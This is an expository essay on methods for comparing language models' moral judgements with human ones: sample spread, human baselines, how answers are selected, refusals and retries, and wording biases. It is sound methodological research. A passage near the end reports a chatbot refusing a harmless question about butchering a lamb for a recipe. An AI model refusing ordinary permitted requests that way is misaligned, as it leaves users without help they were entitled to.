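| One model, ten samples | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.4 |

The model and the people have the same average rating, but the model's ratings don't reflect the people's disagreement. Four people think the act is clearly wrong, four think it is fine, and only two gave the average answer.

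The researcher could raise the temperature until the model's ratings were as spread out as the people's, but the samples still wouldn't be equivalent to answers from ten people. If the researcher asks again next week, the people who gave the act a 1 will mostly give it a low rating again, whereas new samples from the model are drawn independently of the old ones. A person's answers to different questions also tend to be related. Someone who is strict about promises may also be strict about debts, but a strict answer about promises in one sample doesn't make a strict answer about debts more likely in a separate sample.

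Correlations can also hide differences between a model's ratings and people's. *Can AI language models replace human participants* (2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's judgements and people's average judgements across 464 moral scenarios. But if people's averages for five acts were 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a model's ratings were 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 7, the correlation would be perfect even though the model was wrong about four of the five.

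Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared predictions by GPT-4o and an older model, text-davinci-003, with ratings from 940 people. The correlations were high, but Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports clear gaps in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did.

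One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human ratings had 57 distinct values. This is partly because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere between two whole numbers, and a model that predicts one number at a time will often produce a round one. The more serious problem is that the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

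### More decided than people

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, studied the spread of answers directly. They asked nine models to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney, using choices that people had faced in earlier studies. One experiment had 14 such choices and gave each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model went through the series 60 times.

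People's choices went against the majority 17.31 percent of the time. Eight of the models departed from their own usual choice less often, from 0.24 percent of the time for Llama 3.3 to 6.19 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. People regularly chose to flip a coin when given that option, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

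The models' choices also reflected different priorities from people's. They usually matched the human majority when one patient had every advantage and more than 90 percent of people agreed. When the advantages conflicted, most models often chose differently from the majority. For instance, both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient. People usually did too, but might choose the older one if the younger was a frequent drinker in poor health.

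The people's hesitation may not have reflected better reasoning. In Penn State's account of the study by Fetzer (2026), *Who gets the kidney?*, Hosseini suggests that people may flip the coin to avoid accepting agency. Someone who wants to avoid blame will choose the coin, and so will someone who sees that two claims are evenly balanced.

A model can also learn to hesitate without learning which decisions make people hesitate. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more. The models became much better at predicting the decisions. Without a coin option, one rose from 58 to 77 percent correct. With the option, the trained models chose the coin fairly often, but over 60 percent of those choices were on decisions where the person hadn't chosen it.

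In Hubbard and colleagues' tragic trade-offs, where people split about evenly, the models chose the first option in 52 of 60 runs. They had rated the difficulty of these choices at 4.69 on average, close to the 4.93 for routine trade-offs and well above the 2.30 for taboo ones. The paper's title refers to this apparent agonising over choices whose outcome was already settled. That criticism seems too strong, because a person with settled priorities may find a choice painful every time and still always make it the same way. The models also chose the first option over the second by 26 runs to 3 in routine trade-offs, so a bias towards whichever option came first may explain some of the uniformity.

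Both of these experiments used invented cases with two options. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) used real ones from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 replies, about 32 each, and sampled every model once per human reply. They compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of responses in which the model called it acceptable.

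On average across the dilemmas, these shares differed by 25 percentage points for the best GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. The models came close to people when nearly everyone agreed, but on the most evenly divided dilemmas the difference for the GPT models rose to about 34 points. A model that never changed its verdict would be off by about 50 points on an even split, so these models did vary their answers, but not nearly enough to match people.

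Pooling the answers of different models reduced the difference on those dilemmas to about 30 points. Ten forum members picked at random would typically be off by about 15 points by chance on an evenly split dilemma, so the models lean the same way too often to be treated as ten independent people.

The reasons showed a similar pattern. Nine of the ten values that models mentioned most, such as autonomy, care and honesty, were also in the people's top ten. But the top ten accounted for 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of the people's. A typical answer from a model might therefore look normal, and a reader would notice the narrow range of values only after reading dozens.

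Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts so that models would not recognise the forum, but the human replies were to the originals, which complicates the comparison. In a check with two groups, readers mostly understood the same facts from both versions, but a rewrite can keep the facts and lose the tone that made readers angry.

### Whether one model should answer like a crowd

Some critics think it is unfair to compare samples from one model with answers from many people, because people differ from one another. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they don't treat the model as a population. They want to know whether its answers match the spread of human judgement, because many users ask the same deployed system questions.

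This is a good reason to measure the spread, but it doesn't make the human spread the right target. Suppose 60 percent of people would give a kidney to patient A. A model that chose A in 60 percent of runs would match them exactly, but chance would decide who got the kidney. On the most divided dilemmas in Russo and colleagues' study, flipping a coin would match the human spread closely. Libert and colleagues' conditions for moral competence include mostly doing the same thing over repeated runs, so they would count as a strength the steadiness that the kidney study counts as misalignment.

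An adviser can satisfy both demands by giving the same verdict every time and adding that many thoughtful people would choose differently. The kidney prompts required a choice in a fixed format, which left no room for that addition. Open interview questions leave room for it, and a grader can check whether the model mentions the disagreement. A model whose answers don't vary between samples is a poor substitute for a survey, but any one of its answers may still be well reasoned.

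### Which people to compare it with

Researchers often use whichever human answers are easiest to get. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* notes that the human answers in a well-known comparison by Aharoni and colleagues came from undergraduates. Other researchers reuse published data, which saves money but limits the comparison to whoever took part in the original study.

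Barabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave 12 scenarios to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet and compared their answers with data from earlier studies of 1,675 Iranians who spoke Persian and at least one other language. Most of the participants described themselves as Muslim. In one of the earlier studies, 26.9 percent of people said they would push a man into the path of a runaway trolley, 34 percent would flip a switch to divert it, and 39.2 percent would do nothing. Both models chose the switch. One answer from each model does not show whether it would choose the switch nearly always or only slightly more often than the alternatives.

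The human figures also depended on the language of the test. Barabadi and colleagues gave Iranians a scenario about a company threatened by armed rebels. Handing over an employee received the lowest moral rating from 40.3 percent of those who read the scenario in Persian, compared with 20.3 percent of those who read it in English. A description of "the human answer" therefore needs to include the language of the test.

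A broader sample fixes some of this. Kirgis used ratings from a nationally representative sample of Americans and found that models judged disloyalty less harshly than people did, and cruelty and unfairness more harshly. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. He calls the results preliminary. Even if they hold up, a survey average only measures what Americans think, so when a model differs from it, either the model or the average could be wrong.

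Some studies compare models with experts. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* covers a comparison with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and Kilov and colleagues used both non-experts and professional philosophers. A model can do better than non-experts and worse than philosophers, so a report that gives only one of these results can make the same model look impressive or poor.

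| Human baseline | Claim that it can support |
|---|---|
| Students at one university | The model's answers are better or worse than those students' answers |
| People from one country | The same, for that country and the language of the test |
| Members of an online forum | The model does or doesn't reproduce the forum's range of opinion |
| A representative national sample | The model ranks above or below a given share of that country's adults, if the study scored them individually |
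| Professional ethicists | The model's analysis is or isn't up to a professional standard |

Replacing human participants altogether is a more ambitious goal. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) that a model used to simulate people must reproduce the relevant distribution of answers or experimental effects, and must still do so when the prompt, the task or the benchmark population changes. No single baseline in the table can show that a model meets both requirements.

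### A higher standard for an adviser to millions

Perhaps a model shouldn't get any credit for matching the average person. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that AI's influence is a reason to hold these systems to high standards before anyone entrusts them with ethical decisions. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* provides some evidence of that influence. ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on the wording of the question. The researchers showed such advice to 1,851 Americans and found that it affected their judgements. They analysed only the 767 who could correctly say what the advice was and who had given it, so the effect on less attentive readers may differ.

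The number of people who rely on a model matters even if the model makes no more mistakes than a person. Suppose human advisers give bad advice in 5 percent of cases and make their mistakes independently. Someone who consults two of them will get bad advice from both in only one case in 400. If a model also gives bad advice in 5 percent of cases, but always in the same ones, asking it again won't help, and neither will asking a friend who uses the same model.

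This is a good argument for demanding more of a model before millions of people rely on it. It doesn't change how the model's reasoning compares with a person's, because the model's popularity doesn't make the people in the comparison better at moral reasoning. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe to consult should instead compare it with the advice users would otherwise get, which may come from an ethics committee in a hospital but may not be available at all to someone awake at three in the morning.

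## How the answers to be compared are selected

A study usually collects more answers than anyone will grade, so the researchers choose which ones to grade. That choice can determine the result, for example if they compare a model's best answer with a person's only one. In the best-known comparison of human and machine moral judgement, the researchers instead selected the best human answers and kept the model's first ones.

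### The comparative moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test that a computer passes if human judges can't tell its answers from a person's. In 2000 Colin Allen and two co-authors adapted it into a moral Turing test, in which the conversation is about right and wrong. They noticed that a machine could fail by behaving consistently better than a person, because that would give it away. They therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judges say which of the two is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

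Allen and his co-authors imagined judges reading descriptions of what a person and a machine had done. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that even this comparison tests moral judgement instead of conduct. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, moved further from conduct by having judges read short explanations of why somebody else's act was or wasn't wrong.

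They believe theirs was the first such test of a language model. It used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time but now several generations old, so the result is of historical interest. The procedure is still worth examining because they reported it in enough detail for a reader to see the effect of each choice.

### From 68 students to ten passages

1. The researchers took ten scenarios from earlier work. Five involve a moral transgression, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five only break a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.
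2. They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain "in a few sentences" why each act was or wasn't wrong.
3. Two trained raters checked whether each answer had at least 150 characters, addressed the question and gave at least one moral reason. They also graded its quality as high, medium or low, and rated how far they agreed with it. The highest-ranking passages went forward, and a third rater broke ties.
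4. GPT-4 got the same questions. Its answers were much longer than the students', so the researchers added an instruction to answer directly and within 600 characters. They kept its first answer to each of these new prompts, and nobody rated them beforehand.
5. They corrected grammar on both sides where necessary and deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

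The students' passages averaged 324 characters, and GPT-4's averaged 405. About the robbery, the student wrote that the man had hurt an innocent, hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4's passage mentioned the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy and said the money would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm.

The researchers showed the ten pairs to a sample chosen to resemble the US adult population. Of the 363 people who agreed to take part, 64 didn't finish and 13 failed an attention or comprehension check, which left 286. The paper's abstract reports 299, the number before the 13 were excluded.

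Participants compared the passages in each pair on ten qualities, without knowing that a machine had written any of them. Choosing GPT-4's passage counted as −1, choosing the student's as +1 and "no preference" as 0, so a participant's total on each quality could run from −10 to +10. The median participant's average across the ten qualities was −1.40, which means favouring GPT-4's passage in roughly one or two more pairs than the student's.

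The preference was strongest for intelligence (median −3), followed by rationality and agreement (−2), then trustworthiness, virtue, fairness and being a better person (−1). Participants saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotionality or bias. The researchers call the overall effect large (r = 0.64), but this statistic reflects how consistently participants preferred GPT-4 and would be the same if every participant's score were halved.

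Afterwards the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Only seven participants had suspected this beforehand. On average, 71 percent picked correctly, with results ranging from 58 percent for the pair about setting a fire to 82 percent for the pair about trying on a shirt in a shop. *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) reports that participants recognised the AI in about 80 percent of cases, but that figure is the share of participants who got more than half of the pairs right.

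Eyal Aharoni told Dolan that people could recognise the AI because it was "too good". The results by type of scenario don't fit this explanation very well. Participants preferred GPT-4's passages by a smaller margin on the conventional scenarios than on the moral ones, but identified them as the AI's slightly more often (73 percent against 70). When participants were asked how the passages differed, 70 percent mentioned word choice and 70 percent mentioned length.

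### Which way each choice pushes

| Choice | Effect on the quality ratings | Effect on guessing the source |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the top-ranked student passages | Favours the students | Probably makes it harder, by bringing the students closer to GPT-4 |
| Let the raters' agreement affect the ranking | Favours the students if participants share the raters' opinions | Unclear |
| Keep GPT-4's first answers | Gives GPT-4 no benefit from selection | Unclear |
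| Limit the length of GPT-4's answers only | Unclear, since GPT-4 loses room for reasons but may gain from being direct | Makes it harder |
| Correct the grammar | Probably favours the students, who make more mistakes | Makes it harder |
| Delete "In my opinion" | Unclear, though it may make GPT-4 sound surer | Makes it harder, since the phrase marked nearly all of GPT-4's answers |

None of these choices clearly favours GPT-4 in the quality ratings, so selection is a poor explanation of why participants preferred it. Other possible explanations include style, the one named in the title of *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*.

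The raters looked for at least one moral reason, which could have put the students at a disadvantage. In a conventional scenario, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant, the best answer may be that the question isn't a moral one. A ranking that penalised such answers would have excluded some of the most perceptive students. If this happened, it had no obvious effect on the results, because the students came closer to GPT-4 on the conventional scenarios than on the moral ones.

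### The arithmetic of picking the best

If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 68 answers will on average be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, a level that fewer than one answer in a hundred reaches. This average is calculated from the chance that all 68 answers fall below a level x, which is Φ(x)⁶⁸, where Φ(x) is the chance that one answer does.

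Raters don't observe quality directly, though, and sometimes pick an answer that only looks good. If their ratings correlate with quality at ρ, their top-rated answer will on average be ρ × 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in quality.

| Answers to choose from | Perfect ratings | Correlation of 0.7 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
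| 68 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Adding answers to the pool helps most when the pool is small. Choosing from ten answers instead of one gains 1.5 standard deviations, while choosing from 1,000 instead of 68 gains less than one. Better raters can help more than a bigger pool. Choosing from 68 answers with a correlation of 0.7 gains slightly more than choosing from 1,000 with a correlation of 0.5.

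The raters in Aharoni and colleagues' study had only three grades of quality to choose from, and their ranking partly reflected whether they agreed with the student's opinion. The actual gain was therefore probably well below 2.4 standard deviations. If the ranking had a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the chosen passages would still be better than nearly nine in ten of the students' answers.

The ten chosen passages could also have come from ten different students. If half of the variation in quality depends on who is writing and half on how well that writer does on a particular scenario, the best single student would average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean across all ten scenarios, compared with 2.4 for a collection of the best answer to each. Participants may therefore have read a set of human answers that was better reasoned than any one student's.

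### A safer conclusion and an unmeasured gap

Participants preferred GPT-4's passages to ones that trained raters had picked as the best, so they would probably have preferred GPT-4's passages to ordinary student answers by an even wider margin. This assumes that participants and raters have similar taste. If they don't, ρ for the participants could be close to zero, in which case participants would have found the chosen passages no better than the rest.

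Aharoni told Dolan that the researchers wanted to know how a chatbot's moral commentary compares with that of "a typical, college-educated American". The study can't show how large that difference is, because the human passages came from students who were still partway through a degree, and the top-ranked passages were not typical even of those students. Suppose GPT-4's answers were half a standard deviation better than the chosen passages. If those passages were 1.2 standard deviations above the students' average, GPT-4 would be 1.7 above it, and if they were 2.4 above, GPT-4 would be 2.9 above.

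It would have helped to include a second set of pairs using a randomly chosen student answer for each scenario, which the researchers already had. This would have shown how the chatbot compares with a typical student and how much the selection of answers affected the results. Aharoni would like to compare chatbots with philosophy professors next. The meaning of that comparison will also depend on whether the professors' passages are typical of the profession or the best of a large number.

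### The reasons for treating the two sides differently

The researchers write that they chose the highest-ranking student passages to "maximize the ability to falsify our source attribution hypothesis", which was that people wouldn't be able to tell which passage came from the computer. But they had also predicted that people would rate GPT-4's passages higher. If that is right, choosing better student passages brings them closer to GPT-4's and makes them harder to tell apart, so the source hypothesis becomes harder to falsify. The selection instead put the prediction about quality to a harder test. The source hypothesis still failed, since participants did much better than chance.

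The paper's reason for not selecting among GPT-4's answers is that they "are already the result of an extensive selection process", namely training on a huge amount of human text. This confuses training, which makes some answers more likely than others, with picking the best of several answers afterwards. Schooling shapes a student's answers too, but that is no reason to treat a student's first draft as equal to the best of 68. An easy way to check would be to draw 68 answers from GPT-4 for each scenario and let the same raters choose. If training made further selection unnecessary, the chosen answers would be no better than the first ones.

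A better argument for using the first answer is that most people who ask a chatbot a question read the first reply. The researchers come close to this argument when they explain that they used GPT-4's default settings so that the results would apply to ordinary use. However, they acknowledge that one reply per scenario doesn't show how much GPT-4's answers vary, and they recommend drawing several in future.

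Taking the best of 68 answers from both sides would affect the two sides differently, even though it looks fairer. The gain of 2.4 standard deviations depends on how much each source's answers vary, and samples from one model often vary less than answers from different people. If the model's answers varied a fifth as much as the students', selection would raise the students' result by 2.4 of their standard deviations and the model's by about 0.5 of the same unit. To compare typical answers, the simplest fair rule is to draw at random from both sides. To compare the best answers each can give, researchers can select on both sides but should report how much selection raised each result. Kilov and colleagues also used the best human answer for comparison, which raises the same question of what that answer represents.

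### Answers that nobody picked

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) compared answers without ranking them. They collected yes-or-no judgements with short justifications on 60 scenarios from 30 people and from 30 runs each of two GPT-3.5 models, which were already old when the study began. Another 153 people then read these answers one at a time, said whether they agreed with each one, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written it.

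Readers agreed more with the human answers on everyday choices, such as when to buy a new computer. On dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, they agreed more with the models' answers, though this difference was reliable only for the newer model. On dilemmas where the harm is less direct, there was no clear difference.

The models had a smaller advantage here than GPT-4 had over the selected students, even though ordinary human answers should be easier to beat than the best ones. But these models were weaker than GPT-4, and readers knew from the start that some answers came from an AI, so the effect of selection can't be determined by comparing the two studies.

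Garcia and colleagues did discard answers with no clear verdict, such as "it depends" or an argument for both sides. This cut the set with the older model from 3,600 answers to 3,542 and the set with the newer one from 3,600 to 3,420. They don't say how many of the discarded answers came from people, but the totals allow an estimate. If both sets lost the same human answers, people lost at most 58 of their 1,800 answers and the newer model lost at least 122, or about 7 percent, which is more than twice the highest possible rate for people.

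Discarding answers that avoided a verdict was reasonable in a study of whether readers agree with verdicts. But a model's tendency to avoid verdicts is also part of how it handles moral questions, and the comparison omits this tendency because readers never saw those answers.

Leaving out refusals can also reverse a result. Suppose graders mark answers out of 10. A model answers 70 of 100 questions with an average mark of 7, and people answer all 100 with an average of 6. The model seems to be ahead, but if graders had given each refusal a 2, its average over all 100 questions would be 5.5, which is lower than the people's. A refusal doesn't always deserve a 2, because "please talk to a doctor" is sometimes the best answer available. The researcher can report the refusal rate and the results with and without refusals. It also helps to report the people's average on the 70 questions the model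 answered, because the model may have declined the hardest ones.

Retries hide refusals more thoroughly, because they leave no gap in the data. Rashid and colleagues, for instance, replaced incomplete ChatGPT responses with new ones, and reported doing so. Suppose a model answers that Heinz should steal the drug in 50 percent of samples, answers that he shouldn't in 20 percent, and declines to answer in 30 percent. If a researcher keeps asking until it gives a verdict, the results will show 71 percent for stealing and 29 percent against. Without a note about the retries, readers would think the model is more willing to judge than it is.

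### Picking the model's best

Experiments on poetry have directly tested the effect of having people choose among a model's answers. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate sets of poems. They paired human poems with either the machine poem people had picked as the best of a set or one picked at random. Participants could reliably spot the machine's poem when it was picked at random, but not when it was picked as the best.

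The effect of selection behind this result could be small. Participants could be reliably better than chance in one condition and not in the other if their accuracy was, say, 55 percent and 51 percent. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment on Czech poetry, describes the differences that Köbis and Mossink found between the two conditions as small. Selection probably matters more when a model's answers vary widely in quality than when nearly all of them are competent.

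A researcher can also avoid the problem by showing participants every answer collected. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and put ten questions to both the model and Dennett. It collected four answers per question from the model "without cherry-picking" and asked 425 people to find Dennett's among the five. Experts on his work chose correctly 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Because nobody had picked out the best imitations, the result is some evidence of how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble Dennett's.

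Selection is most severe when someone publishes a single conversation as evidence. If a model gives a brilliant answer to a moral question 5 percent of the time, a person who asks 20 times has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The same is true of an appalling answer. Even if 10,000 people each ask only once, when only the most striking reply spreads online, its readers see the most extreme of 10,000 samples.

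Aharoni gives a small example in his interview with Dolan. He told a chatbot that he was a moral psychologist and asked for the pros and cons of butchering a lamb for a recipe, and it refused. He offers this as a sign that companies' restrictions on chatbots often go too far. The refusal shows that this chatbot could refuse a harmless question, but finding out whether it often did so would take repeated attempts with several harmless questions.

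Some systems can draft several answers and select one before the user sees anything. Best-of-many answers are fair evidence only for a system used this way, because the selected answer is its typical answer. If a researcher makes the selection, the result partly reflects the researcher's judgment. People also draft and discard answers, so a human baseline for such a system should give them time to revise.

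### What to disclose

A reader can work out most of these effects if the researchers report four things.

- The pool: how many people and how many model samples there were for each question, including samples from prompts that the researchers later abandoned. Aharoni and colleagues had up to 680 student answers and used ten.
- The rule: who chose the answers and by what criteria, whether they settled the criteria before seeing the answers, and whether they knew which came from a machine.
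- The number discarded, counted separately for people and models and for each reason, such as refusal, missing verdict or low rating. Retries belong in this count.
- The edits: what the researchers corrected, cut or shortened, preferably with the original text alongside.

Explaining how an answer from a single conversation was selected and edited takes only a few lines. Someone who posts a chatbot's impressive answer to the Heinz dilemma could add that it was the best of 20 replies to the same prompt, that four of the others were refusals, and that they cut the last paragraph.

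## How question wording and follow-up questions change the answers

Selecting answers fairly doesn't help much if the question itself favoured one side. An interviewer who asks about Heinz can put stealing first or last among the options without changing the case, so the order shouldn't affect the verdict. Changing "his wife" to "his lawn" is just as small an edit, but it should affect the verdict because Heinz would no longer be trying to save a life, and hardly anyone would still approve of the burglary.

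| Change | Example | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Case 1" becomes "(A)" | Stay the same |
| Order | The option to steal comes second instead of first | Stay the same |
| Polarity | "Should he steal it?" becomes "Should he leave it alone?" | Stay the same, so "yes" becomes "no" |
| A fact of the case | The drug has stopped working | Change, if the respondent approved of the theft |
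| The moral question | "Should he steal it?" becomes "May he steal it?" | Possibly change, since an act can be permissible without being the one to choose |

### Labels and order in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave four models the same kind of scenario, with the two outcomes labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". He used their choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred humans to pets, the young to the old, and so on. Most of the models favoured humans and larger groups, as people do.

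In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment with one of the four models, a small version of Llama 2, and got almost the same results. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" and used the same 50,000 scenarios, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all its apparent preferences reversed.

The original scenarios were unbalanced. In those that set the old against the young, the first option spared the old 6,385 times and the young 2,071 times. A model that ignored age and always chose the first option would therefore have seemed to favour the old by about three to one, and one that always chose the second would have seemed to favour the young by the same margin.

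Oh and Demberg rebalanced the scenarios and tested more models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" at least 95 percent of the time and showed little or no preference on many of the dimensions. Larger models had clearer preferences, though these often differed from the ones in Takemoto's study.

Four open models also answered each question in 16 versions, which combined the two sets of labels with changes such as a different separator or a question mark at the end of the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four, gave the same answer in all 16 versions in only 12.6 percent of scenarios. The other three did so in 1.3 percent or less.

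However, sixteen matching answers is a demanding standard. A model with an independent 88 percent chance of giving its usual answer to each version would match on all 16 only about 13 percent of the time. Oh and Demberg also used a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have changed even if the wording had not. One of their edits arguably changed the question itself, by asking which case is better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving".

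Llama 3.1 70B gave inconsistent answers in an average of 16 percent of comparisons when the two groups differed only in species, 22 percent when they differed only in the number of characters, and 70 percent when they differed only in gender. Each comparison involved three prompts, so coin tosses would have produced inconsistent answers 75 percent of the time. The model therefore had a fairly stable preference for saving humans over pets, but almost no stable preference between men and women.

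Oh and Demberg count this instability against the model's capacity for moral reasoning. But someone who thinks gender shouldn't matter also has no stable answer when forced to choose between a man and a woman. They have to choose on some basis other than morality, and the option's label is as good a basis as any. The smaller models' inconsistency about sparing pets or people is more damaging. They had no trouble following the format, since their accuracy was high when one of the options killed nobody.

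### A lean towards "no"

404 Media gives an example of how a yes-or-no question can mislead. You are on an important call, and your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question is "Do you leave the call to help?" and the other is "Do you stay on the call instead of helping?" Answering "no" to both is a contradiction, and language models tend to do this.

Suppose a model says "yes" in 20 percent of samples when asked about leaving to help the roommate, and "yes" in 40 percent when asked about staying. It therefore chooses to help 20 percent of the time under the first wording and 60 percent under the second. A researcher who used only one question would report either a rather callous model or a fairly kind one. The average is 40 percent, and the model's lean towards "no" moves the result 20 points below or above that, depending on the wording.

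Models may also lean towards inaction. In the roommate question, staying in the meeting is both the unhelpful option and the one that requires no action, so the answer can't show which of these led a model to choose it. A researcher could add a version in which you are already helping your roommate when the meeting begins. A model that stays in the meeting in the original version and stays with the roommate in the new one is favouring inaction.

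*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models tend to favour inaction and to answer "no". The study gave 13 moral dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to 285 people from a representative US sample, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). People often favoured inaction too, but less strongly than the models. The wording affected people's answers somewhat, but they showed no general lean towards "no".

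The models showed both biases again when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and tested 474 more people. The models also showed both biases in everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues later used, but people showed neither in those conflicts.

Cheung and colleagues then looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases. The version without post-training and Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. This suggests that training Llama to be a good chatbot introduced the biases, but the comparison covers only one family of models from 2024, and other developers' training may not have the same effect.

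The Heinz interview opens with a yes-or-no question about an action, "Should he have done that?" A model that leans towards "no" and towards inaction will tend to condemn the theft and then give reasons for its answer. Asking "What should Heinz do?" instead removes the yes-or-no part of the problem.

### Averaging over wordings

Since no single wording is neutral, a researcher can use several and average the results. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues did this for 1,367 scenarios and 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). They asked each question in three styles: choose A or B, repeat the preferred action, or compare the actions and answer yes or no. They presented the actions in both orders for each style, making six question forms.

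For each form, they defined the action likelihood as the total probability of all the outputs that express a preference for the action:

p(action | form) = sum of p(output | form) over all outputs that choose the action

A model can express the same choice in countless ways, so researchers estimated the total probability of those wordings by sampling answers and counting how often the model made that choice. If the model chooses to steal in 9 of 10 samples, the estimate is 0.9. The marginal action likelihood is the average of this probability over all the question forms.

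An average can hide disagreement between the forms, so Scherrer and colleagues also measured consistency:

consistency = 1 − average over forms of KL(p ‖ p̄)

Here p is the action likelihood under one form, p̄ is the average over the forms, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For two actions, it is

KL(p ‖ p̄) = p × log₂(p / p̄) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − p̄))

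The last measure, entropy, is 0 when the model always makes the same choice under a given wording and 1 when it splits its choices evenly between two actions. The table applies these measures to imaginary answers about Heinz, with three wordings instead of six.

| Wording | Likelihood of "steal" | KL from the average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A or B | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Repeat the action you prefer | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
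| Is stealing better than not stealing? | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

The consistency is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58, just below Scherrer and colleagues' threshold of 0.6. The average entropy of 0.55 is below their threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20. They would therefore classify this model as certain but inconsistent, meaning that it usually makes a clear choice, but the choice depends on how the researcher asks.

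Another model might have the same average but choose stealing with a probability of 0.6 under all three wordings. Its consistency would be 1, the maximum, and its entropy would be 0.97, because its answer to the Heinz dilemma is uncertain but doesn't depend on the wording. The entropy of the first model's overall average is also 0.97, but 0.55 of that comes from uncertainty within each wording and 0.42 from disagreement between wordings.

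In 2023, three of OpenAI's smallest models were certain but inconsistent even in easy cases, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude models were mostly certain and consistent. All of these models are now obsolete, but certainty and consistency can be measured the same way in any model.

Scherrer and colleagues gave each of the six question forms equal weight, and they acknowledge that different weights could lead to different conclusions. If nearly all users ask in one style, the average over all six forms may not reflect the answers most of them get. They also set the likelihood to 0.5 when a model gave no valid answer to a form, so a model that declined every question would appear perfectly consistent and exactly undecided.

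### Small edits that change the case

A model's answers can also change too little when new wording changes a scenario's meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in 30 of the 464 scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had closely matched people's average ratings, so that each had a different meaning. In one, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him".

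In the study, 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. The second column of the table gives the average change in rating between the two versions of a scenario.

| Respondent | Average change after rewording | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
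| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

When the scenario was reworded so that the elder was no longer being humiliated, people's average rating for cutting his beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar text instead of similar meaning. The models also differed a good deal from one another. Rewording changed Llama's and Centaur's ratings more than those of the two GPT models, but often in different scenarios from the ones where it changed people's ratings.

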